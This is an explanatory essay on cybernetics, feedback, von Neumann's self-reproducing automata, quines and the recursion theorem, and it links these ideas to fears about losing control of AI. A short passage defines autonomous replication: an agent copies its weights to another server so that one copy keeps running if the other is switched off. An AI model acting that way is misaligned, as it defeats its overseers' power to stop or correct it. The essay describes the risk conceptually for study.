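# Cybernetics, self-producing machines and the fear of losing control of AI

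## What was cybernetics, and what is a self-producing machine?

Cybernetics was the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It took shape in the United States in the 1940s, among mathematicians, engineers and physiologists who thought that a steam engine holding its speed and a hand reaching for a pencil posed the same kind of problem. In *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) took the name from the Greek word for a steersman. He and his colleagues had chosen it in 1947 and applied it retroactively to work they had been doing for years. Around the same time, John von Neumann, a mathematician who took part in the early cybernetics meetings, worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. "Self-producing machine" has since become a loose label for several different things, which can be distinguished once feedback and Turing's idea of a coded description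 have been explained.

### Feedback

Feedback is the return of a system's output to its input, where it can correct or amplify what the system does. A household thermostat is an example. If it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, it turns on the furnace. The furnace warms the room until the thermostat detects 20 degrees and turns it off. Then the room loses heat and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to work out how cold the night is or how long the furnace should run. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the difference from the setting.

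In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. If an electrician wires the thermostat backwards, so that a warmer room brings more fuel, the house keeps heating up until the fuel runs out or the furnace fails.

Let X be the setting, A the factor by which the motor multiplies its input, and λ the share of the output that the loop carries back and subtracts from the setting. The motor's input is then Y = X − λAY, so the output is AY = X · A/(1 + λA). If λ = 1 and A = 10, the output is 0.91 of the setting. If the motor loses half its strength, so that A = 5, the output is still 0.83 of the setting, whereas without the loop it would have dropped by half. Engineers like negative feedback because it makes a machine's performance depend much less on the load and on the state of the motor.

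Delay can make a feedback loop unstable. Wiener analyzed a system that only delays its input, and found that the loop is stable only while the strength of the feedback, λ, is below 1. Each trip round the loop multiplies an error by −λ. At a strength of 0.5, an error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, and dies away. At 1.2, it becomes −1.2, then 1.44, and the swings grow without limit. A badly designed thermostat can make a house swing between too hot and too cold in much the same way.

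Feedback was not new in the 1940s. James Watt's steam engines had a governor, a pair of spinning balls that rose as the engine sped up and closed the steam valve. James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical paper on governors in 1868. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the historian of science Andrew Pickering traces the field's founding to the decision to extend the idea as far as possible, from machines to animals to human intentions.

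### The wartime predictor and the 1943 paper on purpose

That decision came out of a weapons project. The historian Peter Galison recounts in *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994) that on 20 September 1940, with Britain under air attack, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to offer his help. Wiener ended up working on anti-aircraft guns. A shell took up to 20 seconds to reach its target, so a gunner who aimed at the aircraft's current position would miss, and one who assumed it would fly straight would miss if the pilot swerved.

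But a pilot cannot swerve however he likes. Too sharp a turn knocks him unconscious or breaks up the plane, the control surfaces take time to act, and a frightened man tends to do what he was trained to do. So Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow treated pilot and plane as a single machine that moved in regular patterns. They used the statistics of its recent track to look for the mathematical operation on that track that would minimize the mean square error of the forecast.

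Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor did not work well enough. In *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview that shares its title with Galison's earlier article, Najafi and Galison (2003) say that it could make useful predictions only a couple of seconds ahead, and that even 10 seconds was out of range. Officials who watched the device still found its predictions uncanny, as if it had anticipated what a person meant to do. Wiener wrote that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify building special apparatus to predict curved flight, although the government did use the mathematics to smooth data. There was therefore little evidence that a machine had captured human intention. The device made good short-range guesses about only one pilot at a time, since data from one man's flying did not predict another's.

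The gunner was part of the system too, and thinking about gunners led Wiener and Bigelow to suspect that voluntary movement depends on negative feedback. When you pick up a pencil, you somehow keep reducing the amount by which it is not yet picked up, without ordering particular muscles to contract. If that is right, feedback that is too strong should cause an illness, so they asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether he knew of patients who overshoot when they reach for something and then swing back and forth. He did. Doctors called it purpose tremor and often found it with injuries to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. A patient with this tremor can sit quietly, but when he reaches for a cigarette his hand swings past it, then past it again the other way. The match is striking, but physicians already knew of the illness, and the match falls short of demonstrating that the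 brain works like a steering engine.

The three men then wrote a short paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which described behaviour entirely from the outside, by what goes into an object and what comes out. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. They called active behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. By this definition a target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, because its movement tends towards no particular final condition. Nor does a gun, which can just as well be fired at random.

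"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" acknowledged that "may interpret" is vague, and went on to a tighter definition. It reserved the word *teleological*, an old philosophical term for explanation by purposes, for behaviour controlled by its own error, meaning the difference between the object's current state and the final state that counts as its purpose. Scientists had distrusted talk of purposes because it seemed to put the cause after the effect, as though a future meal pulled the cat towards the mouse. But an error signal exists in the present, and even a cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be acts on information it already has.

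Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, but their scheme also includes a purposeful kind without it. In their example, a snake strikes at a frog so fast that no signal from the frog could alter the strike. They seem to resolve this inconsistency by saying that the snake needed signals from its goal at some time, but not during the movement.

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the broad definition in 1950. He asked why breaking down at midnight on New Year's Eve should not count as the goal of a clock that had run for years until then, or killing a passer-by as the goal of a brick that fell off a building. According to Najafi and Galison, Wiener and one of his colleagues accepted in reply that a roulette wheel with a lead weight in its rim is purposeful, and insisted only that the wheel is passive while a guided missile is active.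 This is hard to reconcile with the 1943 paper, which treats purposeful behaviour only as a kind of active behaviour. Taylor seems right about the broad definition, but his objection is much weaker against the narrow one, because no signal about a remaining distance ever changes the brick's path. The narrow definition is the one that lasted, and it lets a machine have a goal without any claim that the machine wants or understands anything.

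### The Macy meetings and Wiener's book

Wiener and von Neumann brought engineers, physiologists and mathematicians together at Princeton in the winter of 1943–44, and the participants found that they could partly understand one another. A series of ten meetings followed under the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, between March 1946 and April 1953, chaired by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. The core group of about twenty included Wiener, von Neumann, Rosenblueth, Bigelow and the logician Walter Pitts, as well as the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson and several psychologists and psychiatrists. At the first meeting von Neumann explained digital computers, Wiener explained self-regulating mechanisms, and Bateson asked whether a computer could learn, or learn to learn.

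*The Macy Conferences*, from the American Society for Cybernetics, makes these meetings sound less like the founding congress of a science than some later writers have. The first five meetings left no published proceedings. The word "cybernetics" entered the title only at the seventh, in 1950, and neither Wiener nor von Neumann came to the eighth or any later one. Von Neumann had wanted a geneticist in the group and picked Max Delbrück, who came once and later called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme". McCulloch, who had to sum up what the ten meetings had agreed on, wrote that the members had learned to know one another a bit better.

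Robots were a small part of the discussions. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, whose count the American Society for Cybernetics reproduces, found that the members discussed robots at most five times. They discussed whether a logic machine could serve as a model of both the brain and the computer seventeen times.

Wiener's 1948 book brought cybernetics to the public. Its unifying ideas are feedback and the message. A thermostat, a telephone and a nerve all transmit signals about which of several possibilities is true, and Wiener, like the engineer Claude Shannon at about the same time, measured information in units of a single choice between two equally likely alternatives. The book also warned about automatic machines, and in the preface to the 1961 edition Wiener wrote that the dangers had since become clearly visible. By then, a rival approach to machine intelligence had developed within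 computer science. Pickering contrasts its picture of the mind as something that reasons using symbols with the cybernetic picture of a brain connected to the world by feedback loops.

### Automata and Turing's universal machine

An automaton is a machine, physical or abstract, that moves from state to state by fixed rules. A coin turnstile is an automaton with two states, locked and unlocked. Inserting a coin unlocks it, and pushing through it locks it again. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a far more capable automaton in *On Computable Numbers*. It has a finite list of states and a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares, which it reads one at a time. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules determines what the machine writes on the square, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next.

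Turing then showed that one such machine can do any computation that the others can. If its tape holds a coded description of another machine, followed by that machine's input, this universal machine looks up the rules in the description and carries them out one by one. Wiener, who discussed cybernetics with Turing in England in 1947, ranked him perhaps first among those who had studied the logical possibilities of machines. But a Turing machine only writes symbols, so a machine that builds things from a description requires a further step.

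### Four meanings of "self-producing"

Von Neumann took that step by studying self-reproduction, in which a machine makes another machine like itself. In his design, which is the standard example, an automaton follows a coded description to build a second automaton, then gives it a copy of the description. The first automaton doesn't have to keep itself in repair to do this.

A self-producing system continually makes its own parts and boundary, whether or not it also makes copies of itself. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this process *autopoiesis* in the 1970s. A nerve cell in an adult brain, for example, replaces its proteins and renews its membrane for decades, usually without ever dividing to make a copy. Of the four processes, only this one is self-production in the strict sense.

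Self-improvement is when a machine makes a more capable version of itself or a more capable successor. An early example is the checkers program Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s. It chose its moves by adding up weighted factors such as the number of pieces on each side and their mobility. From time to time it recalculated the weights from the games it had won and lost, and Wiener reports that it could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. It is a narrow example because the program did not build a second machine or change the learning rules Samuel had written.

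Present-day AI systems contain numbers similar to those weightings, but far more of them. An AI model is a mathematical function, now usually a large neural network, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers inside that function, often many billions, which training adjusts and developers store as files. An agent is a model that a surrounding program connects to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs in a loop, so that the result of each action becomes part of the next input. This loop is feedback in the same sense as a thermostat's.

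Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and runs there without human help. For example, an agent could gain access to a second server, copy its weights and the surrounding program there, and start them up. One copy would then keep running if someone switched off the other.

People often confuse these four. An agent that copies itself to a server builds nothing physical and depends on chips, electricity and an operating system that people made, whereas a machine that physically reproduces has to make its own body. A perfect copy is also exactly as capable as the original, so increasing capability takes something more than copying, perhaps selection among imperfect copies or deliberate redesign. An AI system can also take part in self-improvement without ever copying itself, by helping its developers train a better successor.

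Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain a machine they set going. In cybernetics, "control" usually means a machine's regulation of some quantity, such as the temperature of a room, but in "loss of control" it means people's power over the machine. Either kind of control can fail without the other. When a thermostat breaks, it stops regulating the room's temperature, but the householder can still shut off the fuel. If a target-seeking torpedo turns and homes on the ship that fired it, its feedback is working perfectly, but the crew cannot call it back. People can therefore lose control of a machine that has not copied, repaired or improved itself.

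## How can a machine build a copy of itself?

Von Neumann gave his answer in a lecture at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on the brain, in September 1948. The lecture was published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and he expanded it in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. After his death in 1957, the logician Arthur Burks, who had worked with him on early computers, edited the Illinois lectures and an unfinished manuscript from 1952–53 into *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). To show that a machine could reproduce, von Neumann had to rebut two arguments that it was impossible.

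### Two arguments against self-reproduction

A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and there seems to be a general reason for this. A machine that builds another needs a complete description of the other, plus equipment to interpret the description and carry out the work. So the builder apparently has to contain everything in its product and something more. Each generation would then be simpler than the last, and a machine could never build its equal.

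Living things do make others as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become far more complicated. Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that anyone can come to find either conclusion obvious within a minute, although the two contradict each other. He didn't think biology could settle the question, because nobody understood well enough how organisms reproduced and evolved, so he proposed to study machines on paper, where he could define every part and rule. By "complication" he meant how difficult and involved an object's possible actions are, and he admitted that he had no measure of it.

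The other argument concerns the machine's description of itself. If a machine carries a complete blueprint of itself, the blueprint is part of the machine, so it has to include a picture of the blueprint, which has to include a smaller picture, and so on without end.

Von Neumann quantified this in the manuscript, where his machines are patterns on a grid of square cells. A machine that fits into a rectangle of α by β cells has at most αβ cells. A description of it lists the state of every cell and six numbers for the size and position of the rectangle, with commas between the numbers and a period at the end. That makes αβ + 6 numbers, αβ + 5 commas and one period, which take up at least 2αβ + 12 cells. A machine of 10 by 10 cells would therefore have to fit a description at least 212 cells long into its own 100 cells. Von Neumann thought many variations of the code were possible, but he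 knew of none that directly avoided the difficulty.

### From Turing's tape to a machine tool

Turing had already dealt with a similar puzzle: how one machine can do whatever any other machine can do, even a machine twice its size. His universal machine can stay the same size because the description on its tape grows with the machine it imitates. Von Neumann considered this no more mysterious than a person's ability to read a dictionary and a grammar and follow their instructions.

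Turing's machine only writes symbols, but von Neumann wanted one whose output was made of the same material as the machine itself. He imagined a reservoir with large numbers of each kind of elementary part floating in it, and asked whether someone could build a machine from these parts that would then collect more of them and assemble exact copies of itself.

The answer depends on what counts as a part. The problem is trivial if the parts can include whole organisms or anything else that already reproduces. If the only parts are atoms, the investigator gets stuck on chemistry and never reaches the question of organization. Von Neumann settled on about a dozen kinds of part, each with one simple function, and defended the choice only as common sense.

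### A, B, C and φ

Let X be any machine made of these parts, and let φ(X) be a coded description of it. The description is itself a chain of parts, which serves as a tape. Von Neumann needed three devices.

The constructor A takes a description φ(X), picks the required parts out of the reservoir and builds X. It is a universal constructor, meaning that it can build any machine in a given class from that machine's description. The copier B takes a description and makes another just like it. It does nothing about the contents, much as a tape duplicator works equally well on music and speech. The controller C switches on A and then B, puts the new tape into the new machine and cuts the new machine loose. In the notation that Sayama uses in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, with φ for his symbol for the tape, the work of A and B is:

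A + φ(X) → A + φ(X) + X

B + φ(X) → B + 2φ(X)

Now call the whole assembly D, so that D = A + B + C. If D has the tape φ(X), it produces X with a tape of its own:

D + φ(X) → {D + φ(X)} + {X + φ(X)}

X could be a pump or a clock. D is also a machine made of the elementary parts, so somebody can write out its description, φ(D), and load it into D.

| What happens | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|
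| Somebody loads D with its own description. | D + φ(D) |
| C switches on A, which follows φ(D) and builds a second D with an empty slot for a tape. | D + φ(D), and a D without a tape |
| C switches on B, which copies φ(D) without following it. | D + φ(D), a D without a tape, and a loose φ(D) |
| C puts the loose tape into the empty slot and cuts the new machine free. | D + φ(D), and another D + φ(D) |

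The new machine can now do the same. It has to stay inert while its parent is building it, so in the manuscript von Neumann added a starting signal, a single pulse that the parent sends as its last step.

In his 1949 lectures, von Neumann changed the order so that copying comes before building, and he assumed that building uses up a tape. The copier, B, turns one tape into two. The constructor, A, uses up one as it builds, and the other goes to the offspring. Burks noticed that this leaves the parent without a tape, so it produces a fertile offspring but cannot reproduce again. If B makes three copies instead of two, A can use one, and the parent and offspring can each keep one.

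Von Neumann argued that this isn't circular, even though C's job seems to involve a machine that already includes C. He had defined A, B and C by what they do with any X before he chose a particular X. The engineer also finishes D before writing φ(D), and adding the tape doesn't change D. None of the three devices can reproduce by itself, because A builds machines without tapes, B only makes tapes, and C can do little more than switch things on, connect them and separate them.

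As Sayama points out, D must be among the machines that A can build. The notation does not show this condition, and meeting it is not trivial. If A needed a welding torch to do its work but could not build one, φ(D) would be useless to it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) cites the artificial-life researcher Barry McMullin, who argued that von Neumann obscured this problem by considering only machines that are inactive when finished. McMullin also observed that self-reproduction requires far less than universal construction, since a constructor that could build only D would be enough.

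### Adding a useful device

Universality pays off when the machine is supposed to make something besides itself. Let F be any other machine that A can build, and load D with a tape that describes both, φ(D + F). A builds a new D and an F. B copies the tape, and C puts the copy into the new D:

D + φ(D + F) → {D + φ(D + F)} + {D + φ(D + F)} + F

In the 1949 version the F stays attached to the offspring, but the logic is the same. Suppose F is a pump. In the first round, one constructor makes a second constructor and a pump. If every constructor repeats the process and there are enough parts, ten rounds give 1,024 constructors and 1,023 pumps. Making a different product requires changing only the F portion of the tape, not designing a new machine.

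Von Neumann seems to have cared more about F than about copying for its own sake. According to the historical account *From Idea to Reality*, he saw self-reproduction and evolution as ways to get very complex machines that could solve practical problems. F also let him bring in mutation, because a random change in the part of the tape that describes F doesn't destroy the machine's ability to reproduce.

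### Why the machine has to use the tape twice

The design needs B because having A build the new tape along with everything else leads to an infinite regress. The parent's tape would have to describe D together with a tape, so it would be φ(D + φ(D)). The offspring would then have only the shorter tape φ(D), and would not be a copy of its parent. To give the offspring the longer tape, the parent would need φ(D + φ(D + φ(D))). Each addition to the offspring's tape would make the parent's tape longer too, so the two would never match.

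The tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because B can copy the parent's tape directly. A follows the instructions on the tape, and B duplicates it. The engineer Eric Drexler, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, added that a longer tape doesn't require a more complicated copier. The description can therefore be as long as the rest of the machine requires.

This also answers the argument that a machine can only build something simpler than itself. That is true of A, because the parent is D + φ(D) and A builds only D. B supplies the missing tape, φ(D), since a copier of fixed size can duplicate a tape of any length. Von Neumann called copying the decisive step. Copying doesn't create complexity, because two copies of a tape are no more sophisticated than one, so this shows only that a machine can build its equal. Whether a machine can build something more complex than itself depends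 on what happens when the tape changes, and on his conjecture about a complexity threshold.

In 1949, von Neumann considered whether a machine could copy itself without a separate description, by inspecting itself and building what it found. He imagined a workshop with a tool that could examine any object, list its parts and connections, and make another. If the tool were given a second tool of the same kind to copy, the result would be very close to self-reproduction. He preferred to use a description on a tape because a tape's parts lie in a single line, whereas a machine's parts connect in every direction, making it hard to keep track of which ones the tool has already listed.

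By the time he wrote the manuscript, von Neumann had a better reason for copying from a tape instead of inspecting the original machine. To identify a component, the inspector has to stimulate it and observe how it responds. A working machine may pass the stimulus on and change other parts during the inspection, so the resulting record no longer matches the machine. A tape avoids this problem because it doesn't change while it is being read. Von Neumann also suspected that a machine that derived its description from a live original would run into logical paradoxes of self-reference. This is best treated as a conjecture, since he offered no proof and never filled in the reference to Turing he had planned there. The practical objection to inspecting a running machine doesn't depend on it.

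### A program that prints itself

The same method works in software. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own complete text. The name honours the logician Willard Van Orman Quine. An ordinary sentence can do nearly the same thing:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes down the sentence they just read. The words in quotation marks are the description. The reader copies them once without the marks, as an instruction, and once with the marks, as the description for the next reader.

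Here is a quine in the programming language Python:

```python
t = 'print("t =", repr(t))\nprint(t)'
print("t =", repr(t))
print(t)
```

The first line only stores the text of the two lines below it, under the name t. In that text, \n marks where one line ends and the next begins. So t describes the whole program except the first line.

The middle line prints "t =" and then uses Python's `repr` to print the stored text as a quotation, with its quotation marks and with line breaks still written as \n. The output exactly duplicates the opening line, so the middle line acts as the copier B.

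The last line prints the stored text without quotation marks and turns \n into a real line break, so it outputs the middle line followed by the last line. It does the work of the constructor A, because it converts the description into the working part of a new program. The whole output is the same three lines as the program. Copying comes before construction, as it did in the 1949 lectures. If you delete the middle line, the program still prints the two lines of instructions stored in t, but the output doesn't define t, so it is like a D without a tape.

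Kleene's recursion theorem, which the American logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, guarantees that any general-purpose programming language has programs like this. Since a program is a string of symbols, one can encode its text as a number. Write [n](x) for the output of program number n on the input x. The theorem states that for every computable function g(n, x) there is a program e such that, for every x,

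[e](x) = g(e, x)

In other words, for any computation that takes a program's text and an input, there is a program that performs that computation on its own text and the same input. The function g(n, x) = n, which ignores x and returns the text of n, gives a quine, a program e that prints its own text. Other choices of g give programs that count their own letters, or that print themselves and also solve an equation, just as D can reproduce and also make an F.

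The proof is short. For any program n that takes two inputs, let s(n) be the program that runs n with the text of n fixed as the first input:

[s(n)](x) = [n](n, x)

Making s(n) from n is a mechanical job of attaching a copy of n's text to n. So g(s(n), x) is something a program can compute from n and x, and some program m computes it:

[m](n, x) = g(s(n), x)

Now let e = s(m), the program m with its own text attached. Then

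[e](x) = [m](m, x) = g(s(m), x) = g(e, x)

which is what the theorem claims. Here m plays the part of D, the attached text plays the part of φ(D), and e corresponds to D + φ(D). Sayama calls the usual technique for writing quines exactly the same as von Neumann's.

Sayama recounts a proof by the computer scientist Fred Cohen that no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into those that copy themselves and those that do not. Suppose such an algorithm, S, existed. Someone could then write a program that runs S on its own text, which Kleene's theorem permits, and copies itself only if S classifies it as a program that does not. S would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave. Virus scanners can still recognise many viruses, but every scanner will either miss some self-copying programs, raise some false alarms, or sometimes fail to return an answer.

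A quine stops after printing text that does nothing until somebody runs it, whereas the offspring of von Neumann's machine D + φ(D) starts building as soon as it gets its pulse. Sayama compares this unending chain of reproduction with a machine in Turing's 1936 paper that has to work out its own behaviour and ends up simulating itself simulating itself. He suggests that an organism embodies a never-completed attempt to decide whether its own process will stop. The comparison explains the logic of reproduction better than it explains bacteria, because the two chains have the same form but a dividing bacterium is not deciding a question.

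### The machine in the reservoir

Von Neumann first pictured a self-reproducing machine as a physical object that moves about and handles parts. Burks named it the kinematic model, after kinematics, the branch of mechanics that describes motion without considering forces. The model has eight kinds of part. The fullest account of them comes from three talks that von Neumann gave to a small group of friends in June 1948, which Burks reconstructed from the listeners' notes and memories.

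Four of the parts handle signals. One sends out a pulse if it receives a pulse from either of two inputs, another if it receives pulses from both, and a third if it receives a pulse from the first input but not from the second. The fourth produces pulses. These parts, each with a delay of one time unit, are enough to build the machine's computing circuits.

The other four parts do mechanical work. A rigid girder provides the frame. A fusing organ welds two parts together when it receives a pulse, and a cutting organ separates them. A muscle shrinks to zero length when pulsed and returns to its original length when the pulses stop. To join two girders, the machine places one muscle between them and another between the first girder and the tip of a fusing organ. When stimulated, the muscles pull both girders and the tip together at one point. The fusing organ welds the girders, and the muscles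 then relax. Von Neumann apparently never worked out how the machine would attach the muscles to the girders and detach them again.

Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes the parts as drifting at random on the surface of an endless lake, with the machine floating among them. When a part bumps into the machine, the machine has to identify it. Von Neumann suggested two protruding sensors that would run simple tests. A signal part transmits a pulse, a girder does not, and a muscle contracts. If the part is the one the tape specifies, the machine keeps it. Otherwise it throws the part back and waits for another.

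The tape is a zigzag chain of girders. At each corner, an extra girder that sticks out represents a 1, and a bare corner represents a 0. To change a 1 into a 0, the machine cuts off the extra girder. To change a 0 into a 1, it catches a girder from the lake and welds it on. Because the tape is made of the same material as the machine, B can make a new one from girders floating in the lake.

Nobody built this machine, and von Neumann never completed a design for it. Freitas and Merkle cite an estimate that it could need hundreds of thousands of parts, or even millions. In von Neumann's description, the parts move and join without any force, and no part supplies energy. He meant to return to that, perhaps by adding a battery to the list. The parts are also free and ready-made. In the Illinois lectures he conceded that starting from finished parts had "thrown half of the problem out the window",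 possibly the more important half, because he no longer had to explain how anything makes a muscle or a switch out of molecules.

Von Neumann also left out repair. If a girder cracks, the machine cannot detect or replace it. After the Hixon lecture, McCulloch, the chairman of the Macy meetings, asked about computers that could replace their own parts after an air raid. Von Neumann had no doubt that engineers could design machines to repair themselves under suitable conditions. He blamed the practical difficulty on materials, since a short-circuited vacuum tube does not restore itself the way injured tissue tends to.

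In the same discussion he did show how a machine could tolerate errors. A computer that makes one mistake in every 10¹⁰ operations will make about 100 mistakes in a problem of 10¹² operations. If three such computers work in parallel and compare results after every operation, the majority can overrule any one that disagrees. The arrangement fails only if two of them err on the same operation, and the chance of that happening anywhere in the problem is about one in 33 million, assuming that the computers fail independently. Outvoting a faulty computer doesn't repair it, so a reproducing machine would still need some way of replacing worn parts to last.

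Burks thought the movement of parts was the wrong thing to model. The rules for catching, positioning and welding parts were hard to state precisely, but too unrealistic to teach anyone much about mechanics or chemistry. They also distracted from the questions about organization that von Neumann wanted to answer. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a grid of cells instead, and von Neumann spent his remaining effort on that cellular model.

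### The tape and DNA

In the Hixon lecture, von Neumann said that the description on the tape does roughly what a gene does, and that when B copies it, B performs the fundamental act of reproduction, the duplication of the genetic material. He compared the version with an added F to a gene that reproduces itself and also causes an enzyme to be produced.

Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways. To make a protein, a cell transcribes a stretch of DNA into a related molecule, RNA, and structures called ribosomes read the RNA and join amino acids in the order it specifies. When the cell prepares to divide, enzymes called DNA polymerases copy the DNA letter by letter, whatever the letters stand for. Freitas and Merkle report a comparison in which A corresponds to ribosomes and the machinery around them, B to DNA polymerase, C to the molecules that switch genes on and off, and φ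 to DNA.

The match with a living cell is inexact. D builds a complete second machine out of separate parts, while a cell grows and divides, so each daughter inherits working ribosomes and a piece of the old membrane. The tape also has to specify far more than DNA does. A gene gives the order of the amino acids in a chain, which then folds into a working shape under ordinary physical forces. Rocha's lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (2024) make the general point that descriptions can be simpler when the parts do more by themselves. Von Neumann was aware of something like this in 1948, when he said that a natural gene probably contains only general cues and not a complete description of the organism.

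Some of the chemistry was already known when von Neumann was working. Rocha notes that Oswald Avery and his colleagues had identified DNA as the carrier of genetic information in 1944, four years before the Hixon lecture. But James Watson and Francis Crick did not publish the double helix until 1953, and nobody in 1948 knew how a cell copied its genes or read them. In his 1944 book *What Is Life?*, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had wrongly described chromosomes as "architect's plan and builder's craft in one". The molecular biologist Sydney Brenner, whom Rocha quotes, objected that the genetic code contains only a description of the machinery that carries it out. Von Neumann needed the constructor A as well as the description φ because a description cannot build anything by itself.

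Von Neumann's design seems to have had little effect on molecular biology. Watson and Crick found the double helix by building models and studying X-ray photographs, and biochemists worked out the roles of polymerases and ribosomes by experiment. None of them needed a theory of automata. Brenner later explained the connection to a wider audience. In an interview for Web of Stories, he described the constructor, the copier and the instruction tape as the parts a self-reproducing system needs.

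## Do self-reproducing machines evolve toward greater complexity?

A machine that copies its own tape can build another machine as complicated as itself, but von Neumann also wanted to know whether machines could build something more complicated. At the start of his unfinished manuscript, in Question D, he asked whether an automaton can build exact copies of itself and whether it can also do other construction work. In Question E, which *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) quotes, he asked whether construction by automata can "progress from simpler types to increasingly complicated types".

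His answer rested on a conjecture that machines below a certain level of complication can only make simpler machines, as machine tools do, while those above it can make machines that are equally or more complicated, as organisms do. He spoke of a critical size and a minimum number of parts, but without a measure of complication, nobody can say where he thought the threshold lay. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to measure the threshold by the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing automaton. That length depends on the parts and physical rules available to the automaton. It also only identifies the simplest machine that can copy itself, whose descendants need not be any more complicated.

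### How a machine inherits a change

Von Neumann's case for growth depends on F, the extra device that the reproducing machine D can carry. Suppose a stray event changes one symbol in the part of the tape φ(D + F) that describes F, so that it now describes a slightly different device, F′. The parent then builds a D with an F′ attached and gives it a copy of the changed tape:

D + F + φ(D + F′) → {D + F + φ(D + F′)} + {D + F′ + φ(D + F′)}

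The offspring has the new device and a tape that matches it, so its own offspring will have F′ too, which makes the change a heritable mutation. If F was a pump, F′ may be a pump that leaks or one that moves more water. Reproduction continues in either case, as long as F′ doesn't interfere with D.

A change in the part of the tape that describes D usually ends the line. The parent now builds a D′, in which the welding arm might stop short or the copier might skip every tenth symbol. D′ may still run its pump, but it probably can't produce another working machine. If the copier makes the mistake, the damage appears one generation later. The parent builds its offspring from the correct tape, so that offspring works normally, but it inherits the faulty copy and its own offspring are sterile.

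Some changes to D are harmless. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) describes a 2011 study by Yinusa and Nehaniv of changes to the tape of von Neumann's cellular machine. Some changes produced offspring that could not function, or stopped reproduction partway. Others had no effect on reproduction and passed to the offspring, and some made a lineage more complex. Because Yinusa and Nehaniv engineered the changes themselves, the study shows that the design permits growth in complexity, but not that such growth happens unaided.

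The constructor can build any device in its class, so a long enough series of edits to the tape could lead from a machine with a simple F to one with a very complicated F. Every machine along the way could reproduce, because the edits never touch D. The physicist Freeman Dyson saw the same arrangement in biology. In a 1979 passage that *From Idea to Reality* quotes, he wrote that as organisms become more complex, evolution only has to modify and extend the genetic instructions, not redesign the basic biochemical machinery.

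### Was copying the problem?

In *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, McMullin argues that this path from simple to complicated machines was von Neumann's real subject. He calls the question of how a machine can copy itself "Burks' problem", after the editor. On his reading, von Neumann wanted a wide range of machines, from simple to complex, that could all reproduce and were connected by mutations. He adds that the ability to reproduce is necessary but not sufficient for natural selection.

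Later researchers had trouble defining self-reproduction, which supports him. A growing crystal makes more crystal, but nobody calls it a self-reproducing machine. Burks gave an even simpler example, a grid of cells that can be on or off, where a cell turns on if any neighbour is on. A single "on" cell then reproduces all over the grid. To exclude such cases, Burks required a self-reproducing automaton to be able to compute whatever a Turing machine can. In 1973 Gabor Herman showed that this requirement was not enough by designing cells, simpler than von Neumann's, that spread like a crystal and also contained the working parts of a universal Turing machine.

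Von Neumann had already suggested another solution in 1949, when he said that self-reproduction should include "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations" as well as the ability to make a copy. That requirement makes little sense if he cared only about copying. Rocha reads the Illinois lectures the same way. The manuscript fits McMullin's reading less well, because von Neumann's detailed design work there was for a machine that copies itself. Sayama and Nehaniv point out that he answered the question about growing complexity only in principle and never described an implementation.

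### The 29-state model

The machine in the manuscript is a pattern in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a fixed number of states. At each time step, all the cells update together by the same rule, which depends on a cell's own state and the states of certain neighbours. Von Neumann first thought of a three-dimensional version. Freitas and Merkle repeat his colleague Herman Goldstine's story that von Neumann bought the largest box of Tinker Toys available to build it. Goldstine and Bigelow then showed him that two dimensions were enough.

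In the final design each cell has 29 possible states and responds to the four cells that share a side with it.

| Kind of state | Number | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Unexcitable | 1 | Serves as blank material and insulation |
| Ordinary transmission | 8 | Carries pulses in one of four directions, and is either excited or quiet |
| Special transmission | 8 | Does the same, but its pulses can also turn working cells back into blank ones |
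| Confluent | 4 | Fires only when every cell pointing at it sends a pulse, and can delay or split a signal |
| Transitional | 8 | Appears briefly while a blank cell is becoming a working one |

A cell and its four neighbours can be in 29⁵ combinations of states, or about 20.5 million, and the rule has to cover all of them.

The machine builds by extending an arm, which is a path of transmission cells, into a blank region and sending pulses to the cell at the tip. The first pulse activates the blank cell, and the pattern of pulses and pauses over the next few ticks determines what it becomes. Four pulses in a row make a confluent cell, for example, and one pulse followed by four silent ticks makes a transmission cell that points right. The machine can then move the arm and make the next cell. It can construct any pattern of quiet cells this way, including a quiet copy of itself, which it starts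 once the copy has its tape.

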